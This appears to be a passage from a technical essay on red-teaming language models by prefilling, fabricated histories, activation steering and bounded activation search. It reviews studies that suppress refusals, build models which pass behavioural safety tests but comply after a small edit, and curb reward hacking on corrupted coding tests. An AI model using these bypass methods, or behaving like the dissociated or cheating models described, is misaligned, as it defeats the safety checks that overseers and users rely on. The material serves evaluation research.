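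The sentence did not cause the change by itself. When Rodríguez Salgado combined it with three safe past actions, no model chose an unsafe option in more than 8% of scenarios. The number of unsafe past actions needed to change a model's behavior varied. With one unsafe action and two safe ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe option in 100% of scenarios, while GPT-5.5 did so in at most 3% and rose to 76% only with a second unsafe action.

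The study didn't test a safe record without the consistency sentence, so it can't show how much the unsafe record alone changed any model's behaviour. This matters most for the models with high rates in the first column. Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options, so at least part of the 76% came from their original order.

The rates are also unstable, since each comes from a single run per scenario. Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment but in about 70% in a later experiment that varied the number of unsafe actions, even though both results are for three unsafe actions and the same sentence. This gap of about 20 points between nominally identical conditions seems to be mainly evidence that the measurement is noisy. It seems to be weaker evidence for Rodríguez Salgado's interpretation, which is that Opus 4.7 responds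 to unsafe history more gradually than Sonnet 4.6.

The 98% for Sonnet 4.6 in the second column shows that someone who controls the system prompt and the record can get it to choose harmful actions. This could also happen by accident, but only if a developer wrote the sentence to stop an agent from changing its approach halfway through a job and the agent then inherited a bad log. For an agent that finds earlier misconduct in its history without that sentence in its prompt, the first column gives a closer estimate. That column also fits the low rates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in UK AISI's continuation test, even though that test used long agent transcripts.

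Neither column can be used to predict how working agents would behave, because the models chose from a list, with their reasoning switched off where possible, and never saw the consequences of a choice. The histories were also short summaries written by one author. They lacked the tool output and false starts found in a real log, which an evaluator could get only by replaying recorded work.

### Who can write in the model's turn

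Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls all the text in its context. They can prefill an answer, write the model's reasoning or make up earlier turns of the conversation, so users of these models can already do what Struppek and colleagues tested.

Whether users can prefill a closed model's reply depends on the provider, and Anthropic has become much stricter. It launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without support for prefills. A copy of its *Model Migration Guide* states that requests with a prefill also return an error on Sonnet 4.6. The same is true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, and prefills can cause an error on Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to its notes. A test that starts these models from a prefilled answer no longer shows what an ordinary customer could make them do.

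Customers can't write the model's reasoning either. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company encrypts the reasoning, and customers send the encrypted blocks back with each new message so that the model has the full conversation. On recent models, the service also checks that nothing before a block has changed. If a customer has edited the system prompt, the list of tools or an earlier message, the service rejects the request or, if the customer prefers, continues without the affected reasoning. The check covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since 31 August.

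Anthropic's main reason is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output to copy its abilities. Its developer documentation also mentions a risk closer to red-teaming, that someone could take reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replay it under another, potentially adversarial set. The restriction also prevents outside evaluators from using a useful method, in which they take a real agent run, change one past action and keep the reasoning that followed.

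They can still fabricate a history by rewriting earlier replies and actions, provided they remove the later reasoning or let the service drop it. Anthropic lets developers request a list of dropped blocks with each response, and an evaluator should keep that list. Without the reasoning, the history contains actions with no stated reasons, and the model may behave differently than it would with the reasoning in place.

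Developers can prefill their own models internally, and Anthropic reports results from doing so. Its 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had a section on susceptibility to jailbreaks and prefills. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, most alignment measures improved compared with Sonnet 4.6, but susceptibility to prefills and to harmful system prompts were among the few that got slightly worse.

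According to the release notes, Sonnet 5 has almost the same platform features as Sonnet 4.6, so its customers presumably can't prefill it. If so, the regression is weak evidence of what they could extract. It would still matter if someone stole the weights. If the test used fabricated histories, it might also matter when Sonnet 5 takes over a task from another agent.

The comparison between the two models is also fair if Anthropic used the same prefills and the same number of attempts on both. Even then, their results could differ because one model recognises inserted text more often. UK AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of prefills that opposed its preferences as inserted. To interpret a change in prefill susceptibility, a reader needs to know where the text was inserted, how long it was, who or what wrote it and how many attempts counted as one result.

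## Starting from steered activations

An evaluator with the weights can compute how likely the model was to write a prefilled sentence itself. Sampling never produces a steering edit, so the evaluator has no such probability to compute and needs another argument that the steered state resembles one the model could reach.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

Suppose an evaluator wants to stop a model from refusing. They collect a set D₊ of harmful requests, which the model refuses, and a set D₋ of harmless ones, which it answers. They run the model on each request and record its activation r at one layer and at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read everything and written nothing. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

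v = (1/|D₊|) Σ r(x) − (1/|D₋|) Σ r(y)

Here x runs over D₊ and y over D₋. Averaging cancels most differences between individual requests, such as topic, but not differences between the two sets. If the harmful requests are also longer, v will partly encode length.

Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, though real activations have hundreds or thousands. If activations average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, their difference is v = (2, 0). A new harmful request might give (3.2, 0.5). Adding λv with λ = −1 turns this into (1.2, 0.5). The first number is now close to the harmless average, and the second is unchanged, along with whatever it encodes.

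Mishra and colleagues write the full process as:

r̃_i = F(r̃_<i, s̃_i; Θ) + λv

The tildes mark a steered run. Each steered activation depends on the steered activations before it, so v affects a position both directly and through every earlier position. The steered model may also have chosen the current token s̃_i.

The evaluator still has to choose the layer, the positions and the strength, and each combination gives a different starting state. Mishra and colleagues used a strength of −1 to suppress refusal. For a vector that gives a model an evil persona, they used 2 on a Qwen model but only 1 on Llama and Gemma models, where 2 produced garbage. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, steered only at the first token of the reply, more strongly than usual, and Llama 3 8B Instruct then refused to explain why the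 sky is blue.

### What the theorems prove

Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt produces the same internal state as steering. A model's vocabulary and context window are finite, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, and these produce finitely many states. Those states are isolated points in the continuous space of possible activations, so a matching prompt exists only if the steered state is exactly one of them.

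Adding a random vector to an activation would almost surely give a state that no prompt produces. But a steering vector comes from the model's own activations, so it might be related to the states that prompts produce in a way that makes matches common. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state and the state some prompt produces as a function of the weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, and weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in such a set. To show that the two states almost surely differ, it is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which they do.

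The argument extends the one that *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) used to show that two different prompts almost surely give different activations, and that this remains true after any finite amount of training.

The first theorem covers random vectors added to a randomly initialised model, and Mishra and colleagues extend it to trained models. The second covers difference-of-means vectors. These vectors change whenever the weights do, so the proof needs an example in which the states stay apart anyway, which Mishra and colleagues construct. They assume that the prompts in a contrast set never all share the same token at any position. Taken literally, this assumption fails for real contrast sets because chat software wraps every prompt in the same markers, but the proof could probably be adapted.

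The third theorem concerns a vector designed to make the steered state match a natural one at a particular token. If the same vector is still applied at the next token, the match almost surely fails there.

All three theorems treat activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers round them, and coarse rounding could in principle make two states coincide. The theorems don't cover rounding, but Mishra and colleagues reached the same experimental conclusions with a 4-bit version of the Llama model.

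### Searching for a matching prompt

The experiments used three small chat models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues tested ten prompts with a vector that suppressed refusal and ten with the evil persona.

Mishra and colleagues first tried SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on every steered run. When they made it accept the token with the nearest activation at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt normally.

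This confirms the theorem but adds little to it. The search covers only prompts as long as the original, and the first position has only as many natural states as the vocabulary has tokens. Steering edits that position too, so a vector of any noticeable size will cause a mismatch there.

The second experiment is more informative. A model that has seen many harmful requests followed by compliant answers may start to comply too. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 such examples before a harmful request and measured how far the model's activations were from the steered ones. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model complied more often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other models, the distances stayed roughly level or rose slightly.

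Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two attacks work differently inside the model. That seems right, but it also means a prompt can produce similar behaviour without reproducing steered activations. In another test, the Llama model copied out a steered answer word for word when instructed to, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. An evaluator who searched only for matching activations would have missed both kinds of prompt.

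### Why a missing prompt proves so little

The lack of a prompt that exactly reproduces a steered state doesn't show whether ordinary users could cause the resulting behaviour. For example, a steering vector can be so weak that it changes every next-token probability by less than a billionth. The theorems still apply, so almost surely no prompt produces that exact state, but the original prompt produces practically the same behaviour. The same is true of almost any small continuous change to the activations.

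A result about near matches would be more useful. Next-token probabilities change continuously with the activations, so a natural state close enough to the steered one will give almost the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

The finite number of prompts doesn't rule out a near match to a steered activation. Suppose each activation has 2,048 numbers. Covering a ball in that space with balls half as wide takes at least 2^2048 of them, or about 3 × 10^616. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^620 prompts of just 124 tokens. This count doesn't show that a near match exists, because prompts don't spread their activations evenly through the space.

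A natural state could also be far from the steered one and still lead to the same behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations lie in what they call basins, regions where a model's layers pull nearby activations closer together. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one basin and activations from compliant answers into another. If steering moves the model into a basin that prompts can also reach, later layers may remove much of the difference between the steered state and a natural one. However, their case study of refusal used only a few example requests, and they steered the model from compliance into refusal, the opposite of what a red-teamer wants.

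The theorems rule out the argument that some prompt would produce the steered state, so a claim about users with text access still needs an actual prompt.

### Comparing text with steering

In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues made an early comparison of prompting and steering, using each to try to change how Llama 2 13B chat represented its user. For prompting, they put about 100 statements before each request, such as claims to be curious or law-abiding. For steering, they built vectors from yes-or-no questions about the same traits.

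Without any intervention, the model answered 39% of 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to seem less blatant. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised this to 52%, the highest rate achieved by steering. When the user's personality traits were described in text instead, only the curious user raised the rate significantly. Instructing the model to comply had almost no effect.

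Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that steering was significantly more effective than prompting. But they tried steering at 18 layers and chose the layer with the highest success rate across all the experiments, whereas for prompting they used fixed sets of statements and did not search for text that worked. If we treat the success rates for steering and prompting as independent samples, the 13-point gap between them is slightly less than two standard errors, even before adjusting for the choice of layer.

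*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), a later study of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, found that prompting did about as well as steering. Another model scored how strongly each response showed a given trait, from 0 to 100. For misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, steering averaged 71.3 and a simple instruction to play the part averaged 69.4. Across all the behaviours, steered responses were also much less coherent, averaging 49.3 for coherence against about 88 for prompted ones.

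Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a text attack on actual refusals. They forced each model to begin its reply with "Here" and used 572 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
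| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On five of the seven models, the two attacks' success rates were within 7 percentage points of each other, so steering would have given a close estimate of the forced word's effect. The model in the last row had latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe while an adversary perturbs its activations. This training stopped the forced word completely, but steering still succeeded on 91% of requests. Steering would therefore have given a good estimate for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct but a useless one for the version with extra training, and no one could have told the difference from the steering scores (99% and 91%).

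Mishra and colleagues used a crude scoring method. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrases, so a garbled answer or an unusually worded refusal could count as a success. Four of the models scored between 40% and 56% with no attack. Some of that may be real compliance, but the method can't distinguish it from scoring error. The problem is worse for steering because strong steering often garbles the output.

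The forced word is a prefill, although Mishra and colleagues call it a black-box attack. The table therefore compares two artificial starting states and doesn't show what an ordinary user's message could do. It also includes only one text attack, so the 0% in the last row doesn't mean the model would resist every text attack.

### How large an effective edit can be

A steering vector could work by giving the model the same internal state that a suitable prompt would. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on harmless word tasks. They wrote prompts with ten worked examples followed by a question. In the English-to-Spanish task, for instance, the correct version paired "dog" with "perro". A shuffled version kept the same words but mixed up the answers, so the examples no longer showed the task. They measured the size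 of the natural change as the difference between the model's last-token activations on the two versions.

They then gave the model the shuffled prompt and tried to restore the task with a function vector, a kind of steering vector built from the parts of the model that contribute most to the task. They chose one task, layer and strength for each model in advance, looking for a strong effect, and tested the result on 64 new prompts. A score of 1 in the table means an edit improved the model's preference for the right answer as much as copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one did.

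| Edit at the last token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. When scaled down to that natural size, they had almost no effect. So steering can reliably change an answer without recreating the state that would normally produce it, at least at the layer where the evaluator makes the edit.

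These ratios don't carry over directly to red-teaming. The two versions of each prompt contained the same words, which probably kept the natural change small. Even the real activation from the correct prompt had no effect when Shih and colleagues inserted it at only one layer, so the task must depend on information elsewhere in the model. Red-teamers usually steer at every position.

A difference-of-means vector also has a natural scale. At a strength of 1 or −1, the shift is at most the average distance between the activations for a harmful and a harmless request at the place where the evaluator recorded them, because the average of a set of vectors can't be longer than their average length. The shift may still be unnaturally large at other positions, where the activations for the two sets of requests might hardly differ.

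Another result bears on whether later layers turn a steered state into an ordinary one. Shih and colleagues added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. When they subtracted it soon after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared, and they found no evidence that the model had quickly converted the edit into a self-sustaining task state. This is some evidence against the idea that steering moves a model into a natural basin, although subtracting the vector might have pushed the state back out.

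Activation edits can work better than this. Shih and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They edited the activations to change the value of part of the current state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

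That edit meets the condition Christiano set for pseudo-inputs, because it changes the situation and leaves the response to the model. Evaluators could use a similar check. If an edit is supposed to make an agent believe it has found a leaked password, they can vary the task and see whether the agent's actions change in ways that fit the belief. If the agent behaves badly in the same way whatever the task, the vector is probably causing the behaviour directly.

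### Choosing the strength that does the most harm

Steering has to be strong enough to stop a model from refusing without making it incoherent. Bas and Novak found that as they increased the steering strength, the target traits grew stronger at first and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of quality by assuming that natural activations lie near a thin surface, and that output becomes less valid as steering moves activations away from it. An evaluator who tries several strengths will therefore get several harm rates, and reporting only the highest misleads readers unless they know how the evaluator chose it.

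Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) show in *Breaking Bad* how much can depend on such choices. They audited eight open models using two steering techniques: Universal Steering, which edits every layer, and Representation Engineering, which edits a selected subset. For each model and technique, they looked for the range between steering strengths at which the model mostly refused and those at which it mostly wrote gibberish. Within that range, they picked the strength that produced the most compliant answers to 10 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 others.

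| Model | Universal Steering: strength | Compliance | Representation Engineering: strength | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 86% | 0.9 | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (4-bit) | 0.3 | 91% | 0.5 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49 | 94% | 200 | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | none found | 0% | none found | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8 | 2% | 0.7 | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 57% | 8 | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 2.75 | 1% | 3 | 67% |
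| Phi-4 14B | 2.5 | 55% | 7 | 0% |

Testing the chosen steering strength on new requests avoids one source of inflated compliance rates. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 strengths on 10 requests, and the true compliance rate is 30% at every strength. The best of the 20 will score about 58% on average, purely by luck. On 100 new requests, that same strength would score around 30%. Agarwal and colleagues used separate requests, so this problem shouldn't affect their figures much.

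Even with new requests, the chosen strength is still the one that does the most harm. The resulting rate can support a claim about someone who holds the weights, since that person can tune the strength too. It doesn't estimate how the model behaves across steered states in general, let alone in ordinary use. The choice of technique also matters. Seven of the eight models comply with at least 55% of requests if an evaluator reports the higher of the two techniques' rates for each model, but four comply with 2% or less if the evaluator reports the lower one.

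An evaluator can inflate the rate further by choosing the best strength for each test item. Finlayson and colleagues did this deliberately to find an upper limit when they steered a Llama model from English to Chinese. On Wikipedia text, a single tuned strength made the model's most likely next token Chinese 68% of the time. Choosing the strength for each item after seeing the results raised this to 79%. A safety audit does the same if it counts a request as successful when any strength works.

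The audit tables also omit both the rate of compliance without steering and the rate under a text attack, so it isn't clear how much the steering added or whether a prompt would have done as well. Compliance also doesn't always mean useful help. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the judge, another language model, classed an answer about counterfeiting money as compliant, although it told the user little more than to use a fake bill.

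A search for effective edits can also find ones that work through pathways no ordinary input would use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common edits to activations can trigger dormant behaviour through such hidden pathways. To measure the problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four pretrained models. These pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt and could activate only when an edit pushed the model's later computation outside its usual range. Liu and Chen then optimised edits to switch the pronoun a model would write next. Where the planted pathways caused visibly abnormal activity in single units, the pathways accounted for most of the model's decision in 81–100% of the successful edits.

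It is less clear how often this happens in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of it in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found it in about 30% of successes on a grammar task, but only when they barred the edits from using the model's main pathway. The edits were also trained, which gave them more freedom to find hidden pathways than a difference of means with a single adjustable strength. An evaluator who optimises a vector directly for harmful output is closer to the case Liu and Chen warn about.

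Steering can also make a model look safer than it is. The audit found no strength at which GPT-OSS 120B complied, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the model as robust to both techniques. But it complied with at least 99% of harmful requests when Struppek and colleagues prefilled its answer. The requests were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone with the weights could use either method, so the 0% compliance under steering does not show what that person could get the model to do.

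## Limiting how far the activations are moved

A steering vector is an average over many texts, so a model can resist it and still be vulnerable to a change in some other direction. An evaluator with access to the weights can instead use an algorithm to search, within a size limit, for the change to the activations that makes a harmful answer most likely, but the meaning of the result depends on that limit.

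### Searching inside a ball

Let h be the model's activations at one layer and δ the change to them. The evaluator picks a target, usually a short opening of a compliant answer, and defines a loss L(δ), which falls as the target becomes more likely. The algorithm then repeats one step:

δ ← Π_ε(δ − η∇L(δ))

The gradient ∇L(δ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction, with its size set by η, makes the target more likely. The projection Π_ε then leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε, and otherwise scales it down to length ε. With ε = 5, for example, a step that ends at (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). This keeps the changed activations within a ball of radius ε around the natural ones. The method is called projected gradient descent.

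Some studies limit the largest single number in δ instead of its length, which can allow a much longer δ. For example, if each of an activation's 2,048 numbers moves by 0.1, the length of δ is about 4.5. An evaluator therefore has to report the type of limit as well as its value.

With a radius ε of zero, the search is an ordinary test. With a very large radius, it could replace the activations with those from a different conversation in which the model is already helping, so almost any capable model would fail. At radii in between, a successful search shows that a harmful state exists within ε of the natural one. If the search fails, such a state may still exist, so the result, like the tampering scores, is not a guaranteed upper bound on how well text attacks can do.

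### Models built to pass ordinary tests

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could pass the usual safety tests yet comply with harmful requests after one small edit. They built three such models, which they call dissociated, from small open-weight chat models. Each refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but complies when someone adds a particular vector to its activations at a middle layer. The vector's length is 6% of the average length of the base model's activations at that layer.

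Tests that only observe the model did not expose the weakness. When asked directly, the dissociated models complied with no more harmful requests than their base models did. On 15 requests with simple jailbreak wording, the dissociated Llama model complied with five and its base with none, while the base Gemma model complied with one and its dissociated version with none. A classifier trained on the base model's activations to tell refusals from compliant answers worked equally well on the dissociated model.

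Jiang and colleagues then ran a 16-step search for a direction at the middle layer, limiting the length of the change to the same 6%. As a control, they made random changes of equal size. The table shows how often the models complied, with 60 direct requests and 100 requests for the other tests.

| Model | Direct request: base / dissociated | Search: base / dissociated | Random change: base / dissociated |
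|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% / 0% | 3% / 54% | 1% / 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% / 0% | 9% / 86% | 5% / 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% / 5% | 48% / 82% | 12% / 7% |

The random control shows that the dissociated models do not break under just any disturbance of this size. But a search can beat this control easily, because each activation in the Gemma model has 2,304 numbers and a random vector typically has only about 1/48 of its length along any given direction. The search also outperformed random changes on the unmodified Qwen model, by 48% to 12%. A gap between the search and the random control is therefore not enough to show an unusual weakness, and the evaluator also needs the base model's result as a baseline.

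Jiang and colleagues took the harmful ceiling from a third version of each model, which they had fine-tuned to comply. In one test, they copied each version's middle-layer activations into the base model and had it answer 60 harmful requests.

| Base model | Its own activations | From the dissociated model | From the harmful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 17% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 55% | 52% |
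| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 43% | 77% |

Even the openly harmful model's activations produced only 43% in Gemma, so the method itself transfers harmful behaviour poorly in that model. Relative to this ceiling, Gemma's 17% is a less weak effect than it might look alone. The Llama result exceeds its ceiling by two requests out of 60, so the ceiling is a reference point and not a strict maximum.

An auditor who had fine-tuned a harmful copy for comparison could have found the problem without editing the tested model's activations. At the last token of the prompt, the dissociated models' middle-layer activations were almost as far along the direction from the base model to the harmful model as the harmful model's own. The classifier missed this because it used activations from the answer instead of the prompt.

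### What a comparison can leave out

The dissociated Gemma model is easier to push into compliance than its base. With the same requests, search, limit and judge, it complied in 54% of cases, compared with 3% for the base. The 54% can't be used to forecast harm without a reach probability.

The comparison still requires the edit to be about equally unnatural for both models. Fine-tuning could shrink the natural variation in a model's activations, which would make a change of the same length more extreme. The ranking should also hold at more than one radius. In a separate steering test on the dissociated Qwen model, random vectors up to 12% of the activation length produced at most 12% compliance at any layer. When the vectors were 24% of the activation length, compliance reached 92%. At that strength, a harmful answer could reflect either a specific weakness or general damage, although the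 same random change left the dissociated Gemma and Llama models at 0% compliance.

Limited evidence suggests that the difference matters outside the model's activations. On Llama, an automated search for text suffixes succeeded on 13 of 25 requests to the dissociated model and 4 of 25 to the base model. Jiang and colleagues tried the search on only one of the three models, and they do not claim that prompting alone is enough in general.

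They also found little sign of such weaknesses in models that people use. Among four released, safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-7B complied significantly more often under a targeted edit than under a random one. When steered at 6%, it complied with 16 of 60 requests, compared with eight for the random control. A fifth model, trained not to refuse, complied with 73% of requests without any edit, 87% under random changes and 92% under the search. An evaluator who reported only the 92% would have credited the search with behaviour that the model already showed without it.

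### Measuring distance from natural states

An edit limited to 6% of the activation length may still take the activations well outside their normal range, because much of that length can come from directions in which activations barely vary. The limit therefore doesn't measure how unusual the edited state is.

A better measure is the distance between natural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses the Earth Mover's Distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, to compare natural activations with activations edited in three common ways. As a baseline, it compares natural activations with other natural activations. All three kinds of edit produced distances above the baseline. The function vectors that were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change would also fail this kind of check.

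Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(δ) = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and which numbers vary together. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, so their standard deviations are 10 and 1. A shift of length 5 is 0.5 standard deviations along the first number and 5 standard deviations along the second. The projected change (3, 4) from earlier also has length 5, and its distance D(δ) is √(9/100 + 16/1), or about 4.0. A search limited to a ball of radius 5 would allow all three changes. The evaluator could instead limit D(δ), which would stretch the ball so that it permits large changes only in directions where natural activations vary widely.

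This formula measures only the shift. An edit that moves a very unusual activation back to the average has a large D(δ), even though the resulting state is typical. The evaluator should therefore also measure the edited activation's distance from the natural average.

Mahalanobis distance can fail too when natural states don't form a single cloud. Suppose half of them cluster around −10 and half around +10, and each cluster has a variance of 1. The overall average is 0, so an activation of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although it is 10 standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. In red-teaming, refusals and compliant answers may form separate clusters, and an edit may leave the model between them. Natural states can also lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that steering in a straight line gives next-token predictions further from the intended ones than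 steering along such a curve.

A learned model of normal activations can capture more complicated shapes. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained one on a billion activations that Llama models computed while processing web text. The model is trained to remove random noise added to an activation. If it has learned what normal activations look like, it should reconstruct them well and move unusual ones towards the normal range, so the reconstruction error could measure how far an activation is from normal. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high error might flag unusual activations, but they did not test this.

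An evaluator would first need to know the error on natural activations. When Luo and colleagues replaced Llama 8B's natural activations with reconstructions, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, and by 0.086 in the chat version, which the activation model had not seen in training. The activation model also handles each token separately, so an activation that is normal in a recipe could pass the check in the middle of a chemistry question, where it would be out of place.

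Luo and colleagues also used their model to correct steered activations. When they steered with an evil persona vector, answers at strength 3 with the correction were as fluent as answers at strength 2 without it. Across three personas, the correction produced stronger traits at the same fluency. A red team could apply the correction to a harmful edit and check whether the harm remains. If it does, the harm is less likely to depend on the abnormal part of the edit.

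The simplest check is whether the model still writes and works normally. Strong steering often makes the output incoherent, as *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also found. Incoherent output is good evidence that an edit went too far, but this check can easily miss excessive edits that leave the output fluent. When Jiang and colleagues copied dissociated activations into the base models, at least 98% of the answers were coherent. They note that the activations may still have been unnatural for the base model.

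### Distance and damage are different things

Moving the activations far from their usual values can be harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, an edit can push the activations any distance along it without changing the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes such edits from those that activate a hidden pathway. Activating a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally produces a behaviour, but not a claim about what someone with the weights could make the model do.

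The paper gives a small example with four numbers per activation and two classes, A and B. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the difference between the class averages to one of the B states gives the edited state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A only because of a unit that is inactive for both natural A states. Moving the edited state to the nearest point on the line segment between the two natural A states turns that unit off, and the network no longer classifies the result as A.

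A simple distance check would have missed this, because the edited state is closer to each natural A state (about 0.87) than the two natural states are to each other (about 1.41). The paper warns that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. It recommends reporting any divergence that later layers could respond to, and repeating the edit in different contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the behaviour in another.

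### Capping instead of adding

Steering normally moves every token's activation by the same amount, including those that already have the desired value. Activation capping sets a maximum along one direction and moves only the activations that exceed it. If v is a direction of length 1 and p is how far the activation h extends along it, the two operations are:

addition: h ← h + sv

capping: h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

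Here s is the size of the shift and τ is the cap. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared these methods as ways to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They steered it away from a direction that separated reasoning about cheating from reasoning in which it declined to cheat.

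Off-manifold push measures how far an edit moves activations relative to their natural variation. It is the Mahalanobis length of the shift at each token, averaged over all tokens, with untouched tokens counted as zero. The covariance matrix came from the model's reasoning in 42 unsteered runs in which it cheated.

Meek and colleagues report that capping disturbs the activations less than addition does, but this depends on the cap. Take four tokens with values of 2, −1, −6 and −9 along v. Adding −4 moves each by 4. A cap of −4 moves them by 6, 3, 0 and 0, an average of 2.25. A cap of −8 moves them by 10, 7, 2 and 0, an average of 4.75, which is more than addition does. Measuring the shifts in standard deviations doesn't change this ranking, because they are all along v and are scaled by the same factor.

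The table shows how often the model cheated on the corrupted problems and how often it solved the original versions. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

| Steering | Cheated | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Add −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Add −4 | 2% | 70% |
| Add −6 | 0% | 77% |

Both methods greatly reduced cheating. The differences in solved problems are small enough to be noise, since solve rates of 77% and 70% differ by only four runs. The main evidence for capping is therefore its smaller push, which Meek and colleagues measured on only five runs per setting. An average can also hide large edits. If an intervention moves one token in 100 by 10 standard deviations and no others, the average push is only 0.1, so a report should include the largest push and the share of tokens affected.

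A red team could reverse the method and cap activations along the direction that drives refusal, setting the cap at the highest value found in natural compliant answers. The edited activation would then stay within the natural range along that direction. But the combination of the capped value and the rest of the activation could still be unnatural, because the rest would still reflect a request that the model normally refuses.

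### Rare natural states also look distant

The main objection to a strict limit is that it can exclude the states the red team is looking for. Suppose a dangerous class of states makes up 1 in 100,000 natural states, and the evaluator estimates normal variation from a random sample of 10,000. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing no states from that class. A limit that accepts 99.9% of the sample could then exclude the whole class. Relaxed adversarial training was meant for situations like these.

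A learned model of normal activations has the same weakness. If it moves a harmful state back towards activations typical of ordinary web text and the harm disappears, it may have removed either an artefact of the edit or the rare but natural feature that made the state dangerous.

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give indirect evidence that real attacks can fall outside a reference set. They tested an existing defence that steers jailbroken activations towards refusal. When the defence was trained on one type of jailbreak, its harmfulness score was 8.8% on that type but averaged 32.3% on five others. When it was trained on all six, it scored below 9% on each. The unseen attacks must have differed from the first type in ways that affected the defence, but the scores don't measure how far apart their activations were.

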